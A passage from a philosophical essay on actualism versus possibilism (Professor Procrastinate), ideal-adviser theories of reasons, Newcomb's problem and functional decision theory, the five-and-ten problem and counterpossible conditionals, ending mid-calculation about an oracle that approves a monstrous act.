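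According to **actualism**, he ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best. Declining would lead to 5 and accepting to 0, so he ought to decline. According to **possibilism**, he ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action he *can* follow, which is accepting and writing, so he ought to accept.

The two sides can agree about everything Procrastinate can do and would do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains, they disagree about which of the things he can do count as relevant options. Both usually mean the objective ought, so it doesn't matter whether he knows his own habits.

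The main objection to possibilism is that if Procrastinate accepts today, as it requires, he will bring about the worst result. This is more troubling if a student's life depends on the review. Possibilists reply that he ought unconditionally to accept and write the review, but that he ought to decline given that he won't write it.

Michael McKinsey extends this idea to a ranking of obligations. Suppose Ben can press no button, or press one that kills one, two or three people, and he presses the button that kills three. He has violated a primary obligation to press no button, a secondary obligation to kill only one person, and a third obligation to kill only two. Procrastinate's secondary obligation is to decline, so McKinsey can accept the actualist verdict at that level and keep the possibilist verdict as the primary obligation.

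Christopher Woodard makes the objection with a case that doesn't involve morality. A nervous traveller would benefit from a flight, but if she bought a ticket, she wouldn't board the plane. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether she should buy one. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, answers that boarding is under her control, so she should buy the ticket and board.

Critics of actualism object that it excuses people because of their vices. Procrastinate escapes a duty that a more conscientious professor would have. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today, in which case he will stop there. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

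Possibilism can also be lenient. Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but he would give the money only if he spent tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilism permits him to play video games because one of the best courses he can follow begins that way.

Jackson and Pargetter try to keep both verdicts about Procrastinate. He ought to accept and write if his options are courses of action that run from today until the deadline, but he ought to decline if his options are only the things he can do today. He can't do both, yet they also hold that an ethical theory should never make it impossible to do everything one ought to do. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he accepted and wrote, he would have had no obligation to decline.

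This is ingenious, but it requires denying that if someone ought to accept and write, then they ought to accept. It also gives Procrastinate two instructions for answering one letter.

### What he can control now

On an intermediate view, which Douglas Portmore calls **securitism**, only what an agent can secure by his present intentions counts. Portmore adds that the agent's accompanying attitudes must be permissible. It therefore matters why Procrastinate wouldn't write. He might accept with no intention of writing, although he would write if he decided to today, or he might put the work off however firmly he resolved today to do it.

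| View | He would write if he resolved to today | He would not write whatever he resolved today |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Securitism | Accept | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept | Accept |

Holly Smith moved to a view of this kind because of an example about a driver named Jones, who is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Jones is about to change lanes illegally, without accelerating. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because this would disrupt the traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck. Smith concluded that we shouldn't hold fixed what an agent is freely doing at the moment of choice, and should compare complete options instead. Jones's best option is to stay in her lane without accelerating.

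Possibilists object that securitism still excuses vices if they are stubborn enough. Jacob Ross raises a different objection, using a case in which Satanists will kidnap Sally and corrupt her character. Whatever she intends today, she will kill at least one person in five years, though she will be able to refrain when the day comes. Securitism, which is Portmore's view, implies that it is true today that she ought to kill one person then, but that on the day itself she ought to kill nobody. Ross avoids this by requiring her, at each time, to do the best she can while holding fixed only what isn't up to her at that time.

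### What a forecast of failure adds

Suppose an oracle tells Procrastinate, "If you accept, you won't write the review." If hearing this doesn't change his habits, it doesn't change what he objectively ought to do on any of these views, because actualists had already taken his failure into account and possibilists disregard it.

The oracle's forecast can change what Procrastinate subjectively ought to do. Suppose he had thought himself 70% likely to write the review. Accepting was then worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, more than the 5 he would get by declining. Once he believes the oracle's forecast that he won't write it, accepting is worth nothing. An actualist who goes by Procrastinate's evidence will therefore tell him to accept before he hears the forecast and to decline afterwards. The advice changes when his chance of writing falls below 50%. *Probabilism* offers a solution to the debate between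 actualists and possibilists for agents whose future choices are still open. A possibilist will answer that Procrastinate can still write the review.

A securitist needs a more specific forecast. If Procrastinate would fail to write because he had accepted with no intention of writing, he ought to accept and resolve to write. He ought to decline only if the oracle can truthfully say that he wouldn't write however firmly he resolved to today.

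As with Ada's drinks, the oracle can't truthfully give either forecast if hearing it would shame him into writing the review.

A friend who knows Procrastinate's habits ought to tell him to decline, which seems to support actualism. Fred Feldman replies that the best advice to give may be false. Suppose hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what we tell him. We ought to tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This is a good reply to anyone who infers what Procrastinate ought to do from what his friend ought to tell him. But an oracle has to tell the truth, so if possibilism is correct, and Procrastinate would accept if told "You ought to accept" but then not write, the oracle would do better to say nothing.

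### The ideal self as example or adviser

A better version of Procrastinate would accept the invitation and write the review on time. Some philosophers define what a person should do, or what is good for him, by appealing to an idealised self like this.

*Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy* quotes Peter Railton's definition of a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In Railton's example, Lonnie falls ill abroad and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The definition concerns what is good for Lonnie rather than what is morally right, but philosophers have used the same method to define reasons for action.

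*Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) compares two versions of the method. Under the **example model**, you have reason to do what you would be motivated to do if you were rational. Under the **advice model**, you have reason to do what your rational self would advise you to do.

Michael Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, prefers the advice model. He considers a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got that close. He should stay away, as his ideal self, who knows about his temper, would advise, rather than follow his ideal self's example.

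The squash player's options have the same structure as Procrastinate's. Shaking hands calmly is best, staying away is second best, and walking over and hitting the opponent is worst. A possibilist will therefore ask whether the player could control himself. If he could, perhaps the ideal adviser should tell him to walk over and shake hands calmly. The advice model doesn't settle this, because we must first decide which of the agent's failings the adviser must take as given.

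### The conditional fallacy

The example model fails the squash player because making him fully rational removes the anger that gave him a reason to leave. Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, describes the general mistake. If we define a claim about someone by what would happen under some condition, the definition may fail because meeting the condition would change whether the claim was true. Shope finds this **conditional fallacy** in several theories of knowledge and in ethics, including John Rawls's definition of "good". A bad reasoner may have a good reason to take a logic course, but his perfectly rational self wouldn't enrol because he would have nothing to learn from it.

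The advice model avoids the problem by idealising the adviser and leaving the person who needs advice as he is, but the problem returns if the two have to meet. In *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, Hyun discusses an account on which a person's reasons depend on what she would be motivated to do after meeting an ideal adviser. If Mrs Prideful met such an adviser, she would discover that the adviser was far more rational than she is, and would lose all her ordinary motives, including the motive to eat when hungry. The account therefore implies that she has no reason to eat.

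An oracle can also remove a reason by revealing it. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Nate hates parties unless they take him by surprise, and a surprise party is waiting for him in the next room. This gives him a reason to go in, but the reason would disappear if an oracle told him about the party. Philosophers call such reasons "finkish". They threaten the thesis, defended by Robertson, that we can act on any reason we have. An oracle can easily avoid the problem by telling Nate that he should go in, but not why. Its recommendation is then stable, although explaining it to him would make it false.

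Johnson thinks the advice model gives up too much to escape the fallacy. Smith wanted to preserve **internalism**, the view that a person's reasons must be connected to what could motivate her. The example model builds in this connection because it defines her reasons by what would motivate her if she were rational. But even if an ideal self would advise the squash player to leave, becoming rational might not give him any motive to leave. Johnson concludes that insofar as Smith's model ties reasons to advice, it doesn't express the internalist requirement at all.

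He also thinks the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One way is to give the ideal player a general motive to keep away from people whenever he is liable to hit them. The actual player could then follow that example by leaving. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert defends the advice model against Johnson, arguing that it depends so heavily on the actual agent's psychology that it can yield only internal reasons.

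### Predicting the least regretted decision

A contributor to the discussion site LessWrong made a different complaint, that ideal-adviser accounts are circular. The adviser has to be perfectly rational in pursuing his ends, which on the usual definition means that he maximises some measure of value. But the adviser was supposed to give us a theory of value.

The contributor proposed to predict regret instead, in four steps:

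1. Treat a person as a system whose beliefs and surroundings give each of her possible actions a probability. Don't assume that she has consistent goals.
2. Draw a tree of the moves that she and nature might make up to some future date. The probability of each ending is the product of the probabilities along the path to it.
3. For each ending, give her earlier self what she has learned by then. If this changes the earlier self's most likely action, or if her later self would most likely choose differently when sent back, mark the ending as regretted.
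4. Add up the probabilities of the regretted endings. She should act so as to make this total as small as possible.

Choosing a later date takes more of her experience into account, though the contributor admits that nobody has shown that the total settles down as the date moves further away. (This is regret over a whole stretch of life, unlike the regret immediately after choosing that Pruss considers.)

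One commenter asked why an optimal superintelligence would regret anything, since it would know it couldn't have chosen better with the information it had. The contributor replied that the proposal was for agents who are not optimal. A second commenter pointed out that statisticians already measure regret as the gap between what an agent achieved and what the best available adviser would have achieved. But they measure the gap in units of utility, which the proposal was trying to avoid. A third commenter thought that an investor who accepts a known risk should be prepared not to regret a loss if she believes her model was correct.

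The case of the rescuer and the ten miners shows how serious the investor's objection is. If the rescuer blocks neither shaft, nine survivors come out of one of them, and she learns where the miners were. If she were sent back with this knowledge, she would block that shaft and save all ten, so she is certain to regret blocking neither. If she blocks a shaft at random, she has a 50% chance of saving everyone and regretting nothing. The proposal therefore recommends blocking a shaft at random, although this saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine.

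We could fix this by weighting each regret by the number of lives lost. Blocking neither shaft always loses one more life than the best choice, while blocking one at random loses an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 more. But this requires us to assume a measure of how bad each ending is, which is part of the theory of value that the proposal was meant to avoid.

Procrastinate's case shows another fault in the test. Even if he learned in advance that he would never write the review, he might be flattered into accepting the invitation. His later self might also accept if we sent it back to make the choice again. The test would then not count letting everyone down as a regretted outcome. It predicts what he would most likely *do* with better information, but we wanted to predict what he *should* do. It would also favour a drug that made him content with everything he had ever done.

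### Where the standard comes from

To derive what a program should do from what it could do and what would happen if it did, we also need scores that track something worth having. Suppose we write a program that lists its options, estimates what would happen after each, scores the results and picks the option with the highest score. This is roughly how a chess program chooses its move. But we could write such a program with any list of options and any scores, including scores that track nothing worth having.

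The program can't replace its scores with a forecast of its own choice. In a LessWrong discussion of such programs, one reader imagined a calculator designed to output "whatever I output for 2 + 2", a standard that any answer would meet.

We can't recover the scores just by watching what someone does, either. *Normative assumptions*, a post on the same problem, models a person as a set of goals combined with a way of planning, and argues that behaviour alone doesn't reveal which goals she has. Someone who avoids getting a sword may be a good planner who doesn't want it or a perverse planner who does. If she later says she wanted the sword, we can conclude that she planned perversely, but only if we assume that she reports her regrets correctly. That assumption is usually sensible, but it doesn't come from the evidence.

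Predictions about ideal agents have a similar limit, because we have to specify what makes the agent ideal. Defining reasons by what a "fully rational" person would do is circular if she is by definition someone who does what she has most reason to do, but not if she is only well informed, logical and consistent in her desires. The charge of circularity against ideal advisers is therefore too hasty in Railton's case, since his adviser can start from the desires a person already has. But a well-informed and consistent sadist might advise himself to be cruel. Michael Smith hopes that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, but *Swimming Upstream* argues that his attempt to explain reasons through ideal rationality fails.

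So predicting what an idealised person would choose presupposes a standard of right action, because we have to choose the idealisation first. Railton could accept this, since he offers his definition *as* the standard for a person's good and doesn't claim that the adviser detects some further fact. Once we have settled the standard, a prediction can save us a lot of work, as the friend who calculates faster does. But if an actualist and a possibilist asked an oracle what an ideal adviser would tell Procrastinate, they would first have to agree on whether the adviser may assume that Procrastinate won't write the review.

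## Supposing choices and recommendations that cannot occur

Professor Procrastinate can write his review, although he never will. In some other stories, the agent has to consider acts that the story rules out.

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, makes both boxes transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she foresaw that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees the million must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well. But if the predictor cannot be wrong, no agent sees the million and takes both, because she would have foreseen that choice and left the large box empty.

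Given what you see, you have no chance of taking both, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides 0 by 0 and EDT has no value for taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares leave acts with probability 0 out of EDT's comparison, so you take one box, the only option left. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. He adds that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have denied that probabilities conditional on something with probability 0 must be undefined.

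CDT does assign a value to taking both boxes. Taking both causes you to have $1,000 more, so it is worth $1,001,000. But to reach this figure, you have to suppose that a predictor who cannot err has made a mistake.

### A predictor who can err

The simplest fix is to make the predictor 99% reliable. One in a hundred of the people who would take both boxes then sees a full box and takes both, so calculating the conditional probability no longer requires dividing by zero. Once you can see the million, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so EDT agrees with CDT that you should take both. Because the predictor usually foresees this, followers of either theory will nearly always find the large box empty.

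Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, defends giving every option some positive probability, on the grounds that even someone who knew exactly what you were like a few seconds ago could not be sure what you will do now. Positive probabilities make the formula usable, but they do not guarantee good choices. Hoang imagines a predictor who knows how likely you think you are to choose each of *n* boxes and puts a prize in the first box you think you have at most a 1/*n* chance of choosing. With ten boxes, you must think you are at least 90% likely to miss the prize.

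Giving an action a tiny probability can also mislead an agent. In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent who follows EDT may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she believes that she takes the $100 only when a ray has struck her, she values taking it at −$900. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief about herself stays true. The probabilities conditional on taking the $100 are well defined, but they cover only cases in which a ray strikes her, so she can't use them to work out what she would gain by choosing the $100.

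### How you would respond to the million

We can ask which response to seeing the million it would be best to have, instead of asking what happens if you see it and take both. If you would leave the $1,000, an infallible predictor fills the box and you get $1,000,000. If you would take both, she leaves it empty and you get $1,000. Both suppositions are possible, because someone who would take both never sees the million.

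The predictor's exact rule matters here. Drescher's predictor considers only what you would do on seeing the million. In Schwarz's version, a demon forecasts whether you will in fact take one box, and you can tell the forecast from the visible contents. If the demon cannot err, showing you the contents has the same structure as telling Ada which drink she will order.

| On seeing the million, you take | On seeing an empty box, you take | Box under Drescher's rule | Box under Schwarz's rule |
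|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | Full | Full |
| One | Both | Full | Either |
| Both | Both | Empty | Empty |
| Both | One | Empty | Neither |

A contrary player in the last row makes Schwarz's story impossible, but Drescher's predictor can deal with anyone.

The predictor might discover your response by running a simulated copy of you and showing it a full box. The copy of a two-boxer then sees the million and takes both boxes, although the real two-boxer never sees it. If copies have experiences like yours, you can't tell from seeing the million whether you are the copy. Suppose there is one copy, and its choice determines what is in the real box. Taking both then costs the real player at least $999,000 if you are the copy, and gains you $1,000 if you are the real player. So even a causal decision theorist should leave the $1,000 if she cares about the real player's winnings and thinks there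 is more than a 0.1% chance that she is the copy.

A LessWrong user called dxu claimed more generally that the person in any of these stories may be a merely hypothetical version of you, and that your decision determines whether this is so. When a reader quoted this to Schwarz, he answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. His answer works if the predictor reads a brain scan or proves a theorem, because she need not create anyone who sees the money. It is less convincing if she runs detailed simulations.

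Two-boxers can also object that the best *disposition* to have doesn't settle what to do when choosing between the boxes. Schwarz found that many of his one-boxing students were not following EDT. They thought committing to one box would make the million likely to be there, and they came to agree that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent. But someone who has truly bound herself in advance no longer makes a decision when she sees the boxes.

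Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is rational to act as though you had. They compare the problem to one from Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if you are going to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are safe, paying brings you nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT would not pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Many people think you should pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, though Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same payoff structure. The comparison isn't decisive, because a person may pay the driver out of gratitude or to keep a promise, and nobody owes the predictor anything.

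### When the predictor cannot err and does

The third repair is to reason about the impossible situation directly. Three claims conflict in it: the box is full, you take both boxes, and the predictor cannot err. Under CDT, you can keep the first two claims, so you get $1,001,000. Under FDT, you keep the last two and imagine that the box is empty, even though you can see that it is full, so you get $1,000.

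Keeping all three is worse than useless unless we restrict what can be inferred from them. One commenter on Schwarz's post kept all three for a CDT agent and derived both that she should take one box and that she should take two. The commenter added that one could then conclude that a million and nothing are the same amount.

Nesov suggests that an agent should assume the oracle is correct under every option, which gives a rule for choosing which claim to drop. In the discussion of *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, one comment illustrates this with an oracle announcing that the world will obey the laws of physics. If the agent is deterministic, those laws rule out every option but one, and she should still assume they hold when she works out what would follow from each option.

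With transparent boxes, the stipulation favours leaving the $1,000, since taking it would mean that the other box was empty. But the stipulation also leads Mary to bet on the Red Sox. An agent who uses it needs a way to tell which predictions would really have been different if she had decided differently, and FDT is an attempt to provide one.

### What an FDT agent supposes

An FDT agent treats her way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations as inputs and returns an act. If the function returns "one box" for certain inputs, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. Supposing that it returned "both" for those inputs therefore means supposing a mathematical falsehood. A conditional whose "if" clause could not be true is called a **counterpossible**.

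The agent makes her decision in three steps:

1. She draws a network in which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. One point in the network stands for the output of her decision function, with arrows to her own act and to every prediction or copy of the function.
2. For each act, she sets that point to the act and recalculates everything that depends on it. She leaves the rest alone.
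3. She works out the expected utility of each resulting picture and performs the act that gives the best one.

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) as the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)], where *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* the network, *x* her observations and *V* the value of the outcome. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and means setting a variable directly. CDT's formula instead sets the agent's physical act, so the predictor's forecast stays as it was. It also updates her probabilities on what she has observed, whereas FDT uses her observations to choose which output to set.

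With transparent boxes, the function has one output for the sight of a full box and another for the sight of an empty one. An agent who sees the million sets the first of these. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent would take both on finding the large box empty, she gets:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

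She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see both it and the million. By the same calculation, she should do so whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time, which is much harder to accept than the same advice about a near-perfect predictor.

The calculation assumes that the predictor is trying to work out what her function returns. If the predictor went by the players' shoes instead, she would have no reason to leave the money, even if the predictor's record were equally good. A commenter on Schwarz's post observed that a follower of FDT needs to know how the predictor makes predictions and why they sometimes fail, whereas CDT can treat the predictor as a black box.

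Suppose two people who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. An FDT agent cooperates, because she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* defends this by arguing that you control your own algorithm, and therefore the other player's, since they are the same.

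Schwarz later wrote about a less artificial case, the three pilots problem, which came up in the comments on his post. Three pilots with the same information vote on whether to continue to their destination or divert, and the majority decides. In one version, they should continue unless cosmic rays have disturbed one of them. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement suggests that rays have disturbed one of the pilots. CDT therefore seems to recommend that every pilot vote to divert, even when all three are healthy. Schwarz, who defends CDT, called this perplexing. An FDT agent would treat the healthy pilots' votes as one output and vote to continue.

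Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent suppose that she used a different function. They concluded that this does not help, because she would still have to imagine the predictor, which has studied the function she really uses, treating that function as if it gave another output. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Pearl explained how to infer causal networks from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for FDT's networks.

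### If FDT recommended something else

Schwarz thinks the clearest way to state the theory is that you evaluate an act by asking what would happen if *FDT recommended* it. This supposition covers much more than your present choice, because if FDT recommended taking both boxes, every FDT agent in history who faced the same problem would have taken both.

Schwarz's exchange with a reader includes an extreme example. On Monday, Alice works out what FDT would recommend to Fred if she paid him $20 and later asked for $9 back. It would recommend returning the $9, which amuses her so much that she pays him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid. On Friday she asks for the $9, and Fred has the $20 in his wallet. Under FDT, if he returns the $9 he ends up with $11, and if he keeps it he will have received only $10. FDT therefore recommends that he give her the money, although she has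 no way to take it from him.

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. You could instead suppose that you are the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible. This would work with a predictor who examined your character, but not so easily with a twin on the other side of the universe whose character has no causal connection to yours. Defenders of FDT want an answer in both cases.

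His main technical objection is that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number and accept whatever they can derive from it. If counterpossibles work the same way, we can conclude both that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing and that it would contain a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent also needs only a few counterpossibles, those about how predictions of her would change. This is a fair reply for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function returns, because the alternatives are still open as far as she knows, but it doesn't help one who has finished the calculation and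 wants to know what would have happened if the function had returned something else.

Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities can stay coherent. The agent presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while she supposes that her function returned "both", but those axioms entail that it returned "one box". She is then certain of the axioms and certain that something they entail is false, which violates the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler principles, carries over to FDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

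It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns a different act for this problem should hold fixed the acts it returns for other problems. If she doesn't, FDT might recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent hates exercise but would value being fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym. If she treats every week's decision as the same output, going today means going every week, so she should go. If she treats each week as a separate problem, today's visit achieves almost nothing, so she should skip it. Yudkowsky and Soares say the decisions belong together when there are no relevant differences between them, but they give no test of relevance.

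Defenders reply that some of these complaints also apply to CDT. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, yet under CDT she imagines performing others, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither side can accuse the other of inventing impossible powers. Schwarz answers that when he imagines taking one box, he also imagines that his decision function returned that choice, and he sees nothing impossible in this. The comparison is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature rule out the other acts, but logic does not. We can consistently describe a world with a slightly different past.

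### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz's other objections concern FDT's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can cause the agent $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An FDT agent refuses even after being threatened, because if its function returned "refuse", it would probably never have received the threat.

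Schwarz lowers the demand to $1 and says you should of course pay, because you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. A defender answers that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes errs. Suppose she always threatens people who would pay and threatens a fraction *e* of those who wouldn't. Refusing then costs $1,000,000 × *e* on average. An FDT agent refuses to pay $1,000 if *e* is below 0.1%, but refuses to pay $1 only if *e* is below one in a million. Schwarz grants the point but replies that the blackmailer could be that reliable, in which case FDT would still recommend accepting ruin to save $1.

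He would rather change what agents care about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse blackmail under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her. The defender objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies.

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is wondering whether to have children, and he knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. So under FDT he should have children. A CDT agent in his position knows that he already exists, so he has no children and lives happily.

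This conclusion depends on the figures. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. Let *s* be the chance that his father's decision was the same output as his own, and suppose his father would otherwise have had children regardless. Having children is then worth 10, and not having them is worth 100 × (1 − *s*), so FDT recommends children only if *s* is above 0.9.

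Several readers called the case inconsistent because the father would have chosen misery only if his own existence had depended in the same way on the grandfather's decision, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to choose it. But Schwarz requires only that the man has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. The case seems consistent, since the father could have had the same kind of evidence about the grandfather, and that evidence could have been misleading.

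Another reader argued that the comparison is unfair because the two agents face different payoffs: remaining childless gives a CDT agent a good life, but means that an FDT agent never exists. But this describes the FDT agent's options as FDT does, which is the point in dispute. The man exists whichever way he decides, and he would be happier without children. A defender of FDT does better to accept its advice and say that the benefits of following FDT outweigh the losses in unusual families. That is an argument for having the disposition to follow FDT, and a causal decision theorist can agree with it.

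Schwarz also reverses Newcomb's problem. A demon leaves a box empty if she finds that you *would* take one box in Newcomb's problem, and puts in a million if you would take both, so two-boxers get rich. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such games as unfair because the payoff depends on what you would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks his version is no more far-fetched than the original, and that we can't say which you are more likely to meet without more information about the world.

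### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can run into trouble with impossible suppositions even without a predictor. Suppose a program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own code and searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "If the program takes the $5, it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10, it gets *y*." If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

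This looks safe, but the program uses the "if" of elementary logic. A conditional of that kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so it is automatically true when its first part is false. Let *S* be the sentence "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the program can find a proof of *S*. Since $5 is more than nothing, it takes the $5.
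2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *S* is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is automatically true as well.
3. So if the program can prove *S*, then *S* is true. The program's own proof system can follow this reasoning and prove that conclusion.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a system of this kind can prove "If *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can prove *S*.
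5. So a proof of *S* exists. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

(Because the search must end, a full version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The proof is correct, and *S* is true because the program leaves the $10 bill on the table. The proof is spurious only as a guide to action, since the program would have got $10 by taking the bill. Similarly, the agent who feared cosmic rays had a reason not to take the $100 because she believed she wouldn't take it.

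One remedy is to make the program look first for a proof that it will not take the $10, and to take the $10 if it finds one. Programmers call this playing chicken. It interferes with the first step of the argument, because a proof of *S* no longer guarantees that the program takes the $5 unless the system can also rule out an earlier proof that the program will not take the $10. But this only makes it harder for the program to prove what it will do, and doesn't explain what *would* happen if it did something else.

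An FDT agent with the right network has no difficulty, because setting her output to "$10" makes her winnings $10. But somebody has to put that connection into the network, and that connection is what the program was trying to prove.

### Are all counterpossibles true?

A better account of "would" might determine which proofs the program should ignore. The standard accounts, Stalnaker's and Lewis's, test a "would" conditional in the nearest possible situations where its first part is true. If there are none, the conditional is trivially true. Timothy Williamson defends this consequence.

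Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the consequence with two conditionals about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. The standard accounts make both conditionals true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" does seem true, but "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false.

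Proofs by contradiction seem to support both sides. Schwarz uses them to suggest that anything would follow from an impossible supposition, while Huang and Wen think the standard accounts have trouble making sense of them. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime will accept any conclusion she can derive, but only after she has derived it. Nobody would accept "If there were a largest prime, the moon would be made of cheese" as the first line of a proof. Williamson's supporters can answer that the line is true but useless at that point. That is a reasonable account of mathematics, but it doesn't help an agent choose between options that would each lead to every possible outcome.

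Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that all counterpossibles are true and still keep FDT. They describe the agent's imagined situations as tools for calculation and do not claim that such situations exist. But then they cannot justify the calculation by saying it shows what would happen, and they need another reason to let it guide the agent's choice.

The main alternative adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. Daniel Nolan proposed that a counterpossible is true if its second part holds in the nearest impossible worlds where its first part does. He also proposed that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one, so ordinary conditionals work as before. Francesco Berto has defended similar accounts. These accounts allow the conditional about surprise to be true and the one about sick children to be false.

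These worlds need some internal order, or we could infer nothing about them. Huang and Wen therefore separate worlds that obey classical logic from worlds that don't. For example, gold could not have had atomic number 50, since having 79 protons is part of what makes something gold. But we can suppose without contradiction that it did, and infer in the usual way that it would still be a metal. In worlds that break the laws of logic, their system lets any sentence be true or false independently of the others. "It is raining" can be true there while "It is raining or snowing" is false.

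FDT's supposition fits neither group well. If the agent keeps ordinary logic and supposes that her function returned "both", she has to give up some of the arithmetic from which the function's real output follows. If she keeps all the arithmetic, she has to imagine a world where logic fails, and Huang and Wen's system puts no general limit on what the opaque box contains there.

The agent also has to decide which impossible world is nearest. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the universe both work out 6288 + 1048, and we ask what they would show if the sum were 3159. In one impossible world, both show 3159, so they work properly, as they do in our world. In another, both still show 7336, as they do in our world, but that answer is now wrong. An FDT agent treats the first kind of world as nearer when she supposes that a good predictor's forecast would have changed along with her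 choice. Nolan's theory permits this but doesn't require it.

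## An oracle that says a monstrous act is right

In the Book of Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Abraham builds an altar, ties Isaac to it and picks up the knife before an angel stops him. Some believers hold that God's command would itself make the killing right. If we instead treat the command as testimony about what is right, like an oracle's announcement, then Abraham has heard from the best possible authority that he should do something monstrous.

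In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Immanuel Kant wrote that Abraham should have told the voice he was certain that he ought not to kill his good son, but was not certain, and never could be, that the voice was God's.

Yudkowsky's *The Moral Void* (2008) replaces the voice with a stone tablet, somewhere in the fabric of the universe, that records objective morality. Yudkowsky imagines that you read it and find the words "Pain Is Good", or an instruction to kill people. Kant treats the announcement as evidence, and his Abraham doubts the messenger, whereas Yudkowsky has us suppose that the tablet is genuine and what it says is true, then asks why we should listen to it even so.

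### The announcement as evidence

Suppose Abraham thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that killing Isaac is right, and that the oracle judges right and wrong acts correctly 99.9% of the time. Imagine a million acts like this one, of which one is right. The oracle will almost certainly approve the right one, but it will also mistakenly approve about 1,000 of the others. The probability that the killing is right, given that the oracle approves it, is therefore:

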